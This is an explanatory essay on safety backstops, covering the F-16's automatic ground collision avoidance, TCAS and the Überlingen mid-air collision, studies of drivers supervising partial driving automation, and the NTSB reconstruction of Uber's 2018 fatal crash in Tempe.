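AEB misses some emergencies because manufacturers would rather it brake late than interrupt a driver who is in control. The F-16, a US fighter jet, largely avoids this compromise with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls from the pilot when the jet is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS is the best case for independence between a person and software. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs the crew to climb or descend when air traffic control has let two aircraft come too close. TCAS can fail in a way that the joint-failure formula leaves out.

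### A pull-up at the last possible moment

Auto GCAS prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to react. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cites US Air Force statistics in which such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the F-16's software combines a stored map of the terrain with the aircraft's position and velocity. It repeatedly calculates the path the jet would take if a recovery started now. When that path comes too close to the ground, the flight controls roll the jet upright and pull up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), then return control to the pilot.

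Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots. At constant speed, a 5 g pull takes about 300 metres of height to bring it level. If the jet is upside down and needs a second to roll upright, it loses nearly 150 metres more, so the software can wait until the jet is about 450 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin, before starting the recovery. If the pilot took two seconds to react, a system that only gave a warning would have to do so about 290 metres higher, and the warning would sound in many dives that the pilot had under control.

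Most earlier systems on fighters relied on warning the pilot, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* describes how waiting longer to warn avoids false alarms but leaves a human too little time to recover. The engineers therefore had to persuade pilots to give up control, usually for a second or less. The pilots told one of the engineers, "Take me out of the loop", because they reasoned that anyone with only a split second left had already misunderstood the situation.

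The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Preventing the crash comes last because pilots can switch off or override a system that interferes with their flying, and one that pulled up by mistake in close formation could itself cause a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team decided early on that the system had to be "nuisance free". Researchers also looked for cases in which it might hinder a pilot on ordinary tactical missions, according to Space Daily's *NASA Pioneered Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Operational*.

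This ranking probably leads to few deaths, because the system can stay out of the pilot's way without missing many emergencies. A pilot in control of the jet rarely chooses to go as low as the last point at which a 5 g pull still works. In the F-16, unlike in a car on a fast road, reaching that point is itself good evidence that the person in control has failed.

### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

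Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since the system entered service in late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading Auto GCAS in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

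One of those pilots was a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard, who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The jet fell from about 17,000 feet, and the software began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep. The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder. At 652 knots, a 5 g pull out of a 45-degree dive loses about 800 metres of height, compared with about 300 metres at 400 knots.

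AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions. If that is right, its conditional miss rate is 2%, against about 51% for AEB in front-to-rear crashes. But the 98% describes the system's capability, and its service record is too short to confirm it. Even if the software had never missed, twelve successes in a row would be statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 22%. Counting each success also requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed.

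Flight tests provide a larger sample. Air Combat Command reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, which would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560 if real emergencies resembled the tests. As with AEB on a track, though, tests provide little evidence about conditions the testers did not include.

Public accounts do not clearly identify a crash that a working Auto GCAS should have prevented but didn't. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a fatal crash in Nevada in April 2018 describes the kind of emergency the system is meant for. A pilot in the Thunderbirds display team flew upside down for about 22 seconds, around 5,500 feet above the ground, then pulled down into a half-loop. The force on him went from −2.06 g to +8.56 g within five seconds, and he lost consciousness. He made no deliberate control inputs for about the next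 five seconds and began to move the controls again roughly one second before impact. The crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the software was fitted and active, which the board's summary does not address.

### Why a blackout doesn't affect the software

Pilots fly working jets into the ground because they black out, lose track of which way is up, or focus so hard on a target that they stop noticing their altitude. None of these affects the terrain map or the software's calculation. A blackout is equally likely over easy and difficult terrain, so the software has to handle an ordinary mix of emergencies, much as automatic emergency braking does when a driver is looking at a phone.

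Throughout the flight, Auto GCAS tracks the last point from which the aircraft can recover. A pilot's blackout usually starts well above that point, so the software still has time to act. A driver's delay, by contrast, can leave AEB too little time to brake.

Some problems could still cause both the pilot and the automatic pull-up to fail. AFRL notes that the system relies on GPS and the terrain database, and a pilot flying in cloud also depends on the aircraft's navigation equipment. Defense News' *Here's what caused an Air Force F-16 jet crash off South Korea* (2024) describes a jet whose combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed about 13 minutes into a flight through dense cloud. The failure disabled the pilot's main horizon display, the backup gave wrong readings, and the pilot became disoriented. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to The Torch's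 *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*.

An Auto GCAS that drew its position and velocity from that unit would probably have stopped working when the pilot most needed it. The design rules make this more likely because they rank doing no harm first, and so the software should not pull up based on an unreliable position. This is a correlated failure in the strict sense, even though a pilot's brain and a terrain map have nothing in common.

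Pilot and software also share the engine and the wings, so if the engine fails, the jet may lack the speed to climb over a ridge, whichever of them is flying. The software can miss a mast that isn't in its terrain database, and a pilot in cloud won't see it either. A disoriented pilot who believes the jet is pulling the wrong way can also override a correct recovery. Pilot and software errors are therefore largely independent when the pilot blacks out or fixates on a target, but less so when the pilot is disoriented, which faulty instruments can cause.

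### TCAS and its two kinds of failure

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, so in this case they are the primary. The backstop is TCAS together with the pilots who carry out its orders. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, made the equipment compulsory on larger turbine-powered aircraft from January 2003. (ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system, is the general term in international rules.)

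TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It works out the distance from the delay of each reply and the closing speed from how the distance changes. At cruising height, it typically announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and instructs the pilots to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend. Unlike Auto GCAS, TCAS leaves the pilots to fly the manoeuvre.

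Because TCAS makes its own measurements, a controller's inattention does not affect it. But TCAS and the controller's radar display both use the aircraft's transponder. In September 2006, a business jet's transponder stopped transmitting over Brazil, so controllers no longer had a reliable altitude for the jet and TCAS could not warn either crew. The jet collided with a Boeing 737, and all 154 people aboard the 737 died.

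Engineers measure the benefit of TCAS with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with TCAS ÷ near-collisions without TCAS

Mid-air collisions are too rare to show how well TCAS works, so analysts simulate large numbers of encounters with and without it. They compare the number of near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The risk ratio has two parts. Unresolved risk comes from near-collisions that TCAS fails to prevent. Induced risk comes from encounters that would have ended safely if TCAS had not issued an order. Suppose that TCAS issues orders in 10,000 encounters, of which 100 would otherwise have become near-collisions. If it fails to resolve 8 of the 100, the unresolved part is 0.08, which is also the conditional miss rate. If it also turns 4 of the 9,900 harmless encounters into near-collisions, the induced part is 4 ÷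 100, or 0.04, and the risk ratio is 0.12. Errors in about one harmless encounter in 2,500 therefore account for a third of the remaining risk.

The joint-failure formula has no term for induced risk, because it covers only cases in which the primary has already failed. For a backstop that can itself cause accidents, the full sum is

P(accident) = P(primary fails) × P(backstop misses) + P(primary succeeds) × P(backstop causes an accident)

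with each backstop probability taken in the cases that its term covers. The second term can matter even when the backstop almost never causes harm, because the primary nearly always succeeds. For AEB, it covers needless braking that leads to a collision from behind.

The international design standard for these systems limits the risk ratio in simulated encounters where the crew of the equipped aircraft responds promptly and correctly. The limit depends on the other aircraft.

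| The other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no TCAS | 0.18 |
| Has TCAS, but its crew does not respond | 0.32 |
| Has TCAS, and its crew responds | 0.04 |

A crew that doesn't follow a TCAS order leaves eight times as much collision risk as one that does, and more than if the aircraft had no TCAS at all. A likely reason is that the two aircraft's units coordinate their orders in opposite directions, which limits how freely one unit can change its order when the other aircraft's crew doesn't follow theirs.

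ICAO says a newer design, ACAS X, reduces the remaining near-collisions by about 20%, with fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversed orders. It says the 20% figure comes from the simulation that analysts had used for TCAS version 7.1, so it describes modelled encounters, not airline service.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, shortly after 11:30 p.m. local time, killing 71 people. The Tupolev was carrying more than 40 schoolchildren to Spain. The aircraft had been approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both had working TCAS, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU).

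The last minute went as follows.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 13 | The 757's crew radios that it is making a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

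In the Tupolev's cockpit, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb". The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed TCAS and was the only party to escape criticism, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS. Either set of orders would have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the 757 descended. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would have descended while the 757 stayed level. The Tupolev had lost about 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below a level 757 with slightly more than the normal 1,000 feet of separation.

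By the definition above, Überlingen was an induced collision, because without TCAS the 757 would have had no reason to leave 36,000 feet. This doesn't settle who was to blame. The controller had noticed the conflict very late, as Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports, and the Tupolev's crew disregarded a correct TCAS order. But the collision shows that a backstop can work as designed and still contribute to an accident.

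FAA (2022) describes safety nets as acting in a cascade, with the airborne systems starting only after the controller and the ground-based warnings have failed. At Überlingen, the controller acted too late, but still seven seconds before TCAS did. The usual model of a backup taking over from a failed primary assumes that the primary has stopped giving orders, but a primary that gives them late can be more dangerous than one that gives none.

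The crews also lacked a clear rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. Aviation Safety Network says one cause was that the regulations and operating instructions for TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It also notes that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. The controller's screen did not show TCAS's orders, so he could learn of them only by radio, and he did not register the 757's report.

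The remedy was to give TCAS priority. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that TCAS instructions override everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Controllers must no longer try to redirect an aircraft once its crew has reported a TCAS instruction. Engineers also improved how TCAS reverses its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way. Auto GCAS avoids this kind of conflict by flying the manoeuvre itself, though the pilot can override it. AEB mostly avoids it too, because a driver who brakes is doing the same thing as the software, but the two can conflict if the driver steers while the software brakes.

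### Why air traffic control gets no credit for TCAS

Air traffic control has to be safe enough without TCAS, because international rules forbid authorities to take it into account when they set the spacing between aircraft or decide whether an area needs air traffic services. TCAS removes most of the remaining collision risk, but controllers must still separate aircraft that have it in the same way as aircraft that don't. In ICAO's published wording, their procedures "shall not take account of ACAS-dependent aircraft capabilities".

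An invented example shows why the rules matter. Suppose that air traffic control alone would allow 10 collisions per billion flights, and that TCAS, with a risk ratio of 0.1, reduces this to one. If the authority counted TCAS towards its safety target, it could let controllers make ten times as many errors and return to 10 collisions per billion flights. The calculated risk would be the same as before TCAS, and the whole benefit would have gone into closer spacing or cheaper staffing. If the true risk ratio then turned out to be 0.3, because pilots respond less reliably than simulated ones or because a transponder fault defeats both air traffic control and TCAS, there would be 30 collisions per billion flights, three times as many as before TCAS.

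With the rules in place, the same mistake about the risk ratio does much less harm. Collisions would rise from one to three per billion flights, still fewer than the original ten. Independence is very hard to prove for failures this rare, so it helps that an authority that doesn't rely on the backstop doesn't need to know precisely how well it works.

The rules hold air traffic control to a stricter standard than the combined risk alone would require, which results in delays and fees for airlines and passengers. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, makes a distinction that helps to justify this stricter standard. Controller tools help people plan and carry out their work, whereas a safety net exists solely to alert a pilot or controller to imminent danger. If controllers planned traffic on the assumption that TCAS would resolve some of the conflicts, TCAS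 would become part of the primary system, and the only remaining backup would be the pilots' eyesight.

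## Experiments on people who supervise driving software

Air traffic controllers have to work as though TCAS did not exist, whereas manufacturers of partial driving automation openly rely on the driver as a backup. If the software fails to detect a stopped lorry, they count on the driver to brake. Safety therefore depends on how well people watch the software. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch machines, and researchers have more recently tested drivers in this role on test tracks and public roads.

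### What the watcher has to do

A person at the wheel corrects the steering every few seconds, and a lapse in attention soon shows as a drift towards the edge of the lane. A person watching software gets no such reminder, because the car usually stays in its lane even when nobody is paying attention. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* describes a 1948 experiment on this kind of monotony, in which the psychologist Mackworth asked British radar operators to watch a rigged clock for two hours and look for errors in its sweep. Their accuracy fell sharply after 30 minutes, and in more recent versions of the experiment, accuracy fell similarly after 15.

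Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. It is a separate problem, and it is partly reasonable. Someone who has seen the software slow down for 1,000 queues has good reason to expect it to slow for the next one, and each success makes checking seem less worthwhile. But the next queue may end in something none of the others did, such as a lorry parked across two lanes, and the driver can't tell from past successes which situations the software has never met.

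The watcher also has less time to react than a driver would. Suppose that software travelling at 70 mph normally begins to brake four seconds before it would reach a stationary queue. Until then, the watcher can't distinguish software that is about to brake from software that has failed to detect the queue. To stop in time on a dry road, full braking has to begin about 1.7 seconds before the car would reach the queue, so the watcher has about 2.3 seconds to see that the car isn't slowing, decide to act and press the pedal. A driver could have started braking several seconds earlier. A watcher could too, but would then have to take over at every queue, including those the software would have handled.

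Software often fails without sounding an alarm. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested how people react when automated steering fails this way. Reaction times, and how much they varied, depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy people were. A model built from the results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that people first responded to hazards significantly later when software was driving than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision.

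### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on track and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

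The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability groups were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those for whom reliability changed.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady condition included automation that was consistently poor. The result therefore supports the claim that people check less when a system's performance gives them no reason to revise their opinion of it. That claim is narrower than the one the result is often taken to prove, that better automation makes people worse at monitoring it.

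When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. The experiment suggests that complacency affects how people divide their attention between competing tasks. This seems encouraging for partial automation, since a supervising driver has no second task such as managing fuel, but drivers can create one by picking up a phone. Mackworth's operators got worse even with only one task, though he tested them for two hours at a stretch.

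*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later synthesis of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice can't overcome it. This matters for companies that pay professional operators to watch their test cars, as Uber did in Tempe.

### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it anyway

Inattention is harder to fix because it involves more than where people look. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom helped develop automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that followed another around a test track at up to 70 km/h. For 30 minutes, special software steered the car and kept its distance almost perfectly. The car ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the participant's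 car would reach it.

In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 people to supervise the car but gave them little other guidance and no reminders. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one person had begun to steer before it did.

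In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The 76 participants received warnings if they looked away too much. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about their role and the car's limitations. The other 60 had received about half an hour of training, with videos, which explained that the car could not detect some objects in the road. Still, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle.

Holding the wheel didn't help drivers avoid a crash. Of the 30 trained drivers who also received reminders to keep their hands on it, nine crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who received no reminders, a difference that could easily be chance. Seven of the nine who crashed after receiving reminders had their hands on the wheel before the collision. In the second experiment, all five drivers who hit the rubbish bag were looking along the car's path throughout the last five seconds. Most of the drivers who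 crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Victor and colleagues compare this to two players who each leave a ball to the other.

Going by the published percentages, nine of the 60 trained drivers glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, and six of those nine crashed. Of the 51 who kept looking ahead, ten crashed. Watching the road therefore seems to have lowered the risk a great deal, but about one in five attentive drivers still failed to act in time.

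The 28% is a direct estimate of a human backstop's conditional miss rate (95% confidence interval roughly 19% to 39%). This figure and the 51% for AEB in front-to-rear crashes cover very different failures. The AEB rate comes from all kinds of reported crashes, many of them on fast or wet roads. The Volvo drivers faced one staged obstacle at moderate speed, and most had been warned during training about that kind of failure.

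The setting may also have made people less careful than they would be in traffic. There were no other cars nearby, the inflatable car did not look real, and a safety driver was on board. Some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Drivers who crashed reported trusting the car more, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. But they gave these ratings afterwards and may partly have been explaining their inaction. Nobody drove manually past the same obstacles, so the study can't show how many of the 21 crashes were due to supervising rather than driving.

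### Four weeks on public roads

Field studies avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but the software rarely fails badly while researchers are recording. So these studies mostly measure drivers' attention, which is only indirect evidence of how well drivers would respond to a failure.

In the best-known of these studies, IIHS and MIT lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the longer drivers used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. At the start, they behaved much as they did when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.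 Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, Reagan said in a statement quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020).

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, extended the work to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A, made up mostly of the original ten drivers, drove before two updates to Volvo's software, group B between them and group C after both. The researchers used video of motorway driving to record how often drivers did things that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

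| Group and weeks | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, with Pilot Assist | Both hands off, with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 1.5% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 2.0% | 7.9 |

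Groups A and B were more careful with the software than without it for the first two weeks, then became much less careful. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. Group C also drove more on motorways, and its training had emphasised the system's benefits instead of its limitations, so the software updates may have had little to do with the difference.

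The last column gives reason for caution about the size of these changes. Group A's 6.2% with both hands off is less than four minutes of driving, and group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming. Phone handling with Pilot Assist rose from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time in group A but fell in the other two groups. Group C provides far more data, but its increase in overall distraction compared with manual driving was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

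NHTSA's *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions* was larger and found no such problem. Its 120 drivers each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. They covered 70,384 miles with speed and steering control both active, about eight times the distance in the entire 29-driver dataset. They did other things while driving, but this was unrelated to whether they were using the automation, and they responded well when the car asked them to take over. None of those requests was linked to any of the study's five minor crashes or 66 near-crashes.

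The two results may be more compatible than they look. Over the full month, groups A and B in the Volvo study were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist, and about 14% and 12% without it. These monthly averages don't show the reversal between the first and second halves. A request to take over also alerts the driver to the failure, which makes it much easier to deal with than software that fails to brake without warning.

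### The Autopilot drivers who never missed

The strongest evidence that drivers can back up the software comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They recorded Tesla drivers on the road and examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off. Reviewers agreed that 8,729 of these involved a "tricky situation", meaning a challenging one that could in theory have led to a crash. They judged that the driver had anticipated the situation or responded in time in every case, which the researchers called "functional vigilance".

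Slashdot's *MIT Study* gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. Drivers acted in anticipation in 90.6% of them and responded rapidly in 4.5%. The other 4.9% fell into a separate category, and none involved a slow response or a missed hazard. The anticipatory cases show good judgement about when to stop relying on the software, which is part of supervising it, but they provide little evidence about what happens when software fails unexpectedly. The roughly 390 rapid responses come closer to testing that. With no misses among 390 representative cases, the true miss rate would probably be below 0.8%, far lower than the 28% on Volvo's track.

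The cases were not representative, however, because the researchers started from occasions when Autopilot had been switched off. A driver who didn't notice a software mistake would have had no reason to switch Autopilot off, so the mistake would not have entered the sample unless something else ended the drive. The dataset was therefore much more likely to include errors that drivers corrected than errors they overlooked. Crash reports have the opposite bias because they leave out errors that a backstop corrects.

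The sample of drivers was also unusual. Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, points out that the researchers recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, whose enthusiasts and shareholders might want to make Autopilot look safe. Participants who borrowed MIT's cars had passed a check of their driving records and received more training than an ordinary buyer. Niedermeyer is a long-standing critic of Tesla and admits that his poor relations with Fridman may have affected his view, but these objections to the study's design don't depend on his opinion of Tesla or Fridman.

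Severe failures were too rare for the MIT study to capture. Its drivers covered about 112,500 miles with Autopilot on, and the data contain no crashes. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 126 million kilometres (about 78 million miles) of motorway driving. That is roughly 700 times the distance driven with Autopilot in the study, so a system much more dangerous than an ordinary driver could easily have had no serious crashes over the study's mileage.

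Fridman and colleagues suggested a reason for the drivers' vigilance that fits well with the flight-simulator results. Autopilot was imperfect, and drivers who had seen it perform poorly knew its weaknesses. They encountered a tricky situation about once every 13 miles, which gave them a lot of practice. If that explains the result, drivers may become less vigilant as the software improves.

Even drivers who respond in time may be paying less attention. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* examined 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot without an emergency, and found that their glances away from the road were longer while it was on. If a car regularly needs help at motorway exits, its driver can look away between exits and still take over at each one, but that habit will not protect the driver if the software fails to react to a lorry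 stopped somewhere it has always worked.

### Reminders, cameras and training

Manufacturers argue that they can keep the driver engaged, and attention reminders do change behaviour. IIHS and MIT lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS, 2024). The car used a steering-wheel sensor to check for the driver's hands and issued 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles. About half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

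Between the first week and the fourth, escalated warnings per mile fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond to the first reminder in time. But first reminders became 26% more frequent. In the seconds around each one, drivers spent more of their time looking away, doing other things or keeping their hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner afterwards. They had learned from the reminders to nudge the wheel, which was all the sensor could measure.

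A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to satisfy with a nudge. In the second Volvo experiment, a person in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered the warnings, doing the job of a very good camera. Compared with the first experiment, the typical driver's share of off-road glances lasting more than two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Some of this may have been due to the more detailed instructions. Yet five of the 16 drivers still hit the rubbish bag, all while looking ahead, so better gaze tracking alone would not have helped them. (Production cameras can also miss inattention that a human observer would catch, as Ford's did.)

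The Volvo study can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the only drivers who received none were in the car that braked by itself. The reminders probably prevented some, because drivers crashed much more often after glancing away.

The evidence for training is weaker. In the Volvo study, 16 of the 60 drivers who had received the longer training crashed (27%), compared with 31% of those who had only read the manual, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results in DeGuzman (2019) were more encouraging. Its 16 drivers had been trained to recognise predictable failures. When one was approaching, they changed how they monitored the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in unpredictable failures. The study had no untrained group, so the training may explain only part of this difference. Training also can't prepare people for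 failures that the instructors don't know about.

Google gave up on the human backup after an early trial in which its own employees supervised its driving software. By 2016 the project, now Waymo, was aiming for a fully self-driving car. The decision is evidence of how seriously Google took the problem, but it provides no miss rate to compare with Volvo's. Richard Hawkins, in the University of York's *Driver assist*, calls the choice between full and partial automation difficult, because driver assistance that works correctly undoubtedly makes cars safer.

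*Adaptive automation* contrasts systems that make a distracted person take over from the software with systems that let the person drive and bring in the software when the person is distracted. The first kind returns control to people when they are least prepared for it. The second kind uses the driver camera to restore the older arrangement, in which the software is the driver's backup.

### When better software makes the driver worse

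More reliable software leaves the driver fewer errors to correct, but it may also make the driver less likely to correct each one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The rate of joint failures is the software's error rate multiplied by the fraction of those errors that the driver misses.

The risk falls as long as the number of errors falls by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. In the invented example below, a driver supervises four versions of the same software, and every uncorrected error causes a crash.

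| Version | Software errors per million miles | Driver's conditional miss rate | Joint failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software, alert driver | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Better software, driver less alert | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Better software, driver much less alert | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Excellent software, driver asleep | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

In the second row, the driver is five times as likely to miss an error as in the first, but the software makes only a tenth as many, so the risk halves even though the driver is much worse at catching errors. In the third row, the software is as good as in the second, but the driver is twenty times as likely to miss an error as in the first. The risk is therefore double that in the first row, even though the software is more reliable.

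The harm from complacency is limited because the miss rate can't exceed 100%. Once the software alone makes fewer than one error per million miles, the total risk must be lower than with the early version, whatever the driver does. The dangerous stage is between the two, when the software is good enough for people to stop watching but still makes errors they need to correct.

It is unclear how steeply the miss rate rises in real cars. NASA's studies of cockpits found that people have more trouble monitoring automation as it becomes more foolproof, according to Scientific American. A meta-analysis of 18 studies, cited by Victor and colleagues, found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering from failures. But the meta-analysis compared how much of a task was automated, not how reliably the automation worked.

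After Volvo's 2017 update, the steering cut out less often, which makes the update the closest thing to a road test of the paradox. Drivers in the next group were distracted more with Pilot Assist in their last two weeks, at 24.7% of the time against 18.8%, but they kept their hands on the wheel more. Both figures come from so few minutes of driving that one or two people's habits could explain either difference.

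Lower risk than with the previous version is also not enough to justify putting the software in charge, because the same person might be safer driving with AEB as the backstop. Suppose that arrangement would produce 0.8 joint failures per million miles. Supervising the better software would then be safer at a miss rate of 5% but two and a half times as dangerous at 20%. The risks would be equal at 8%, well below the 28% miss rate on Volvo's test track, although drivers in traffic might do better.

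## Tempe, 2018: an automatic brake switched off in favour of a human monitor

Uber paid people to watch software drive and take over if it failed, as Volvo's employees had done for half an hour on a test track. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a factory-fitted AEB system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software drove, so the only backup was one operator in the driver's seat.

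The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The times below come from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about the 45 mph speed limit.

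| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classifies her as a stationary vehicle | Looking down |
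| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reverts to an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
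| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

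The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, but the software misinterpreted their data. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she had been walking across the road for several seconds. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

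When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the collision, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to bring it from 43 mph to a stop in about 21 metres. Full braking could therefore have prevented the collision only if it had begun almost immediately. Instead, the software suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to verify the hazard and for the operator to take over. After that second, it was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe.

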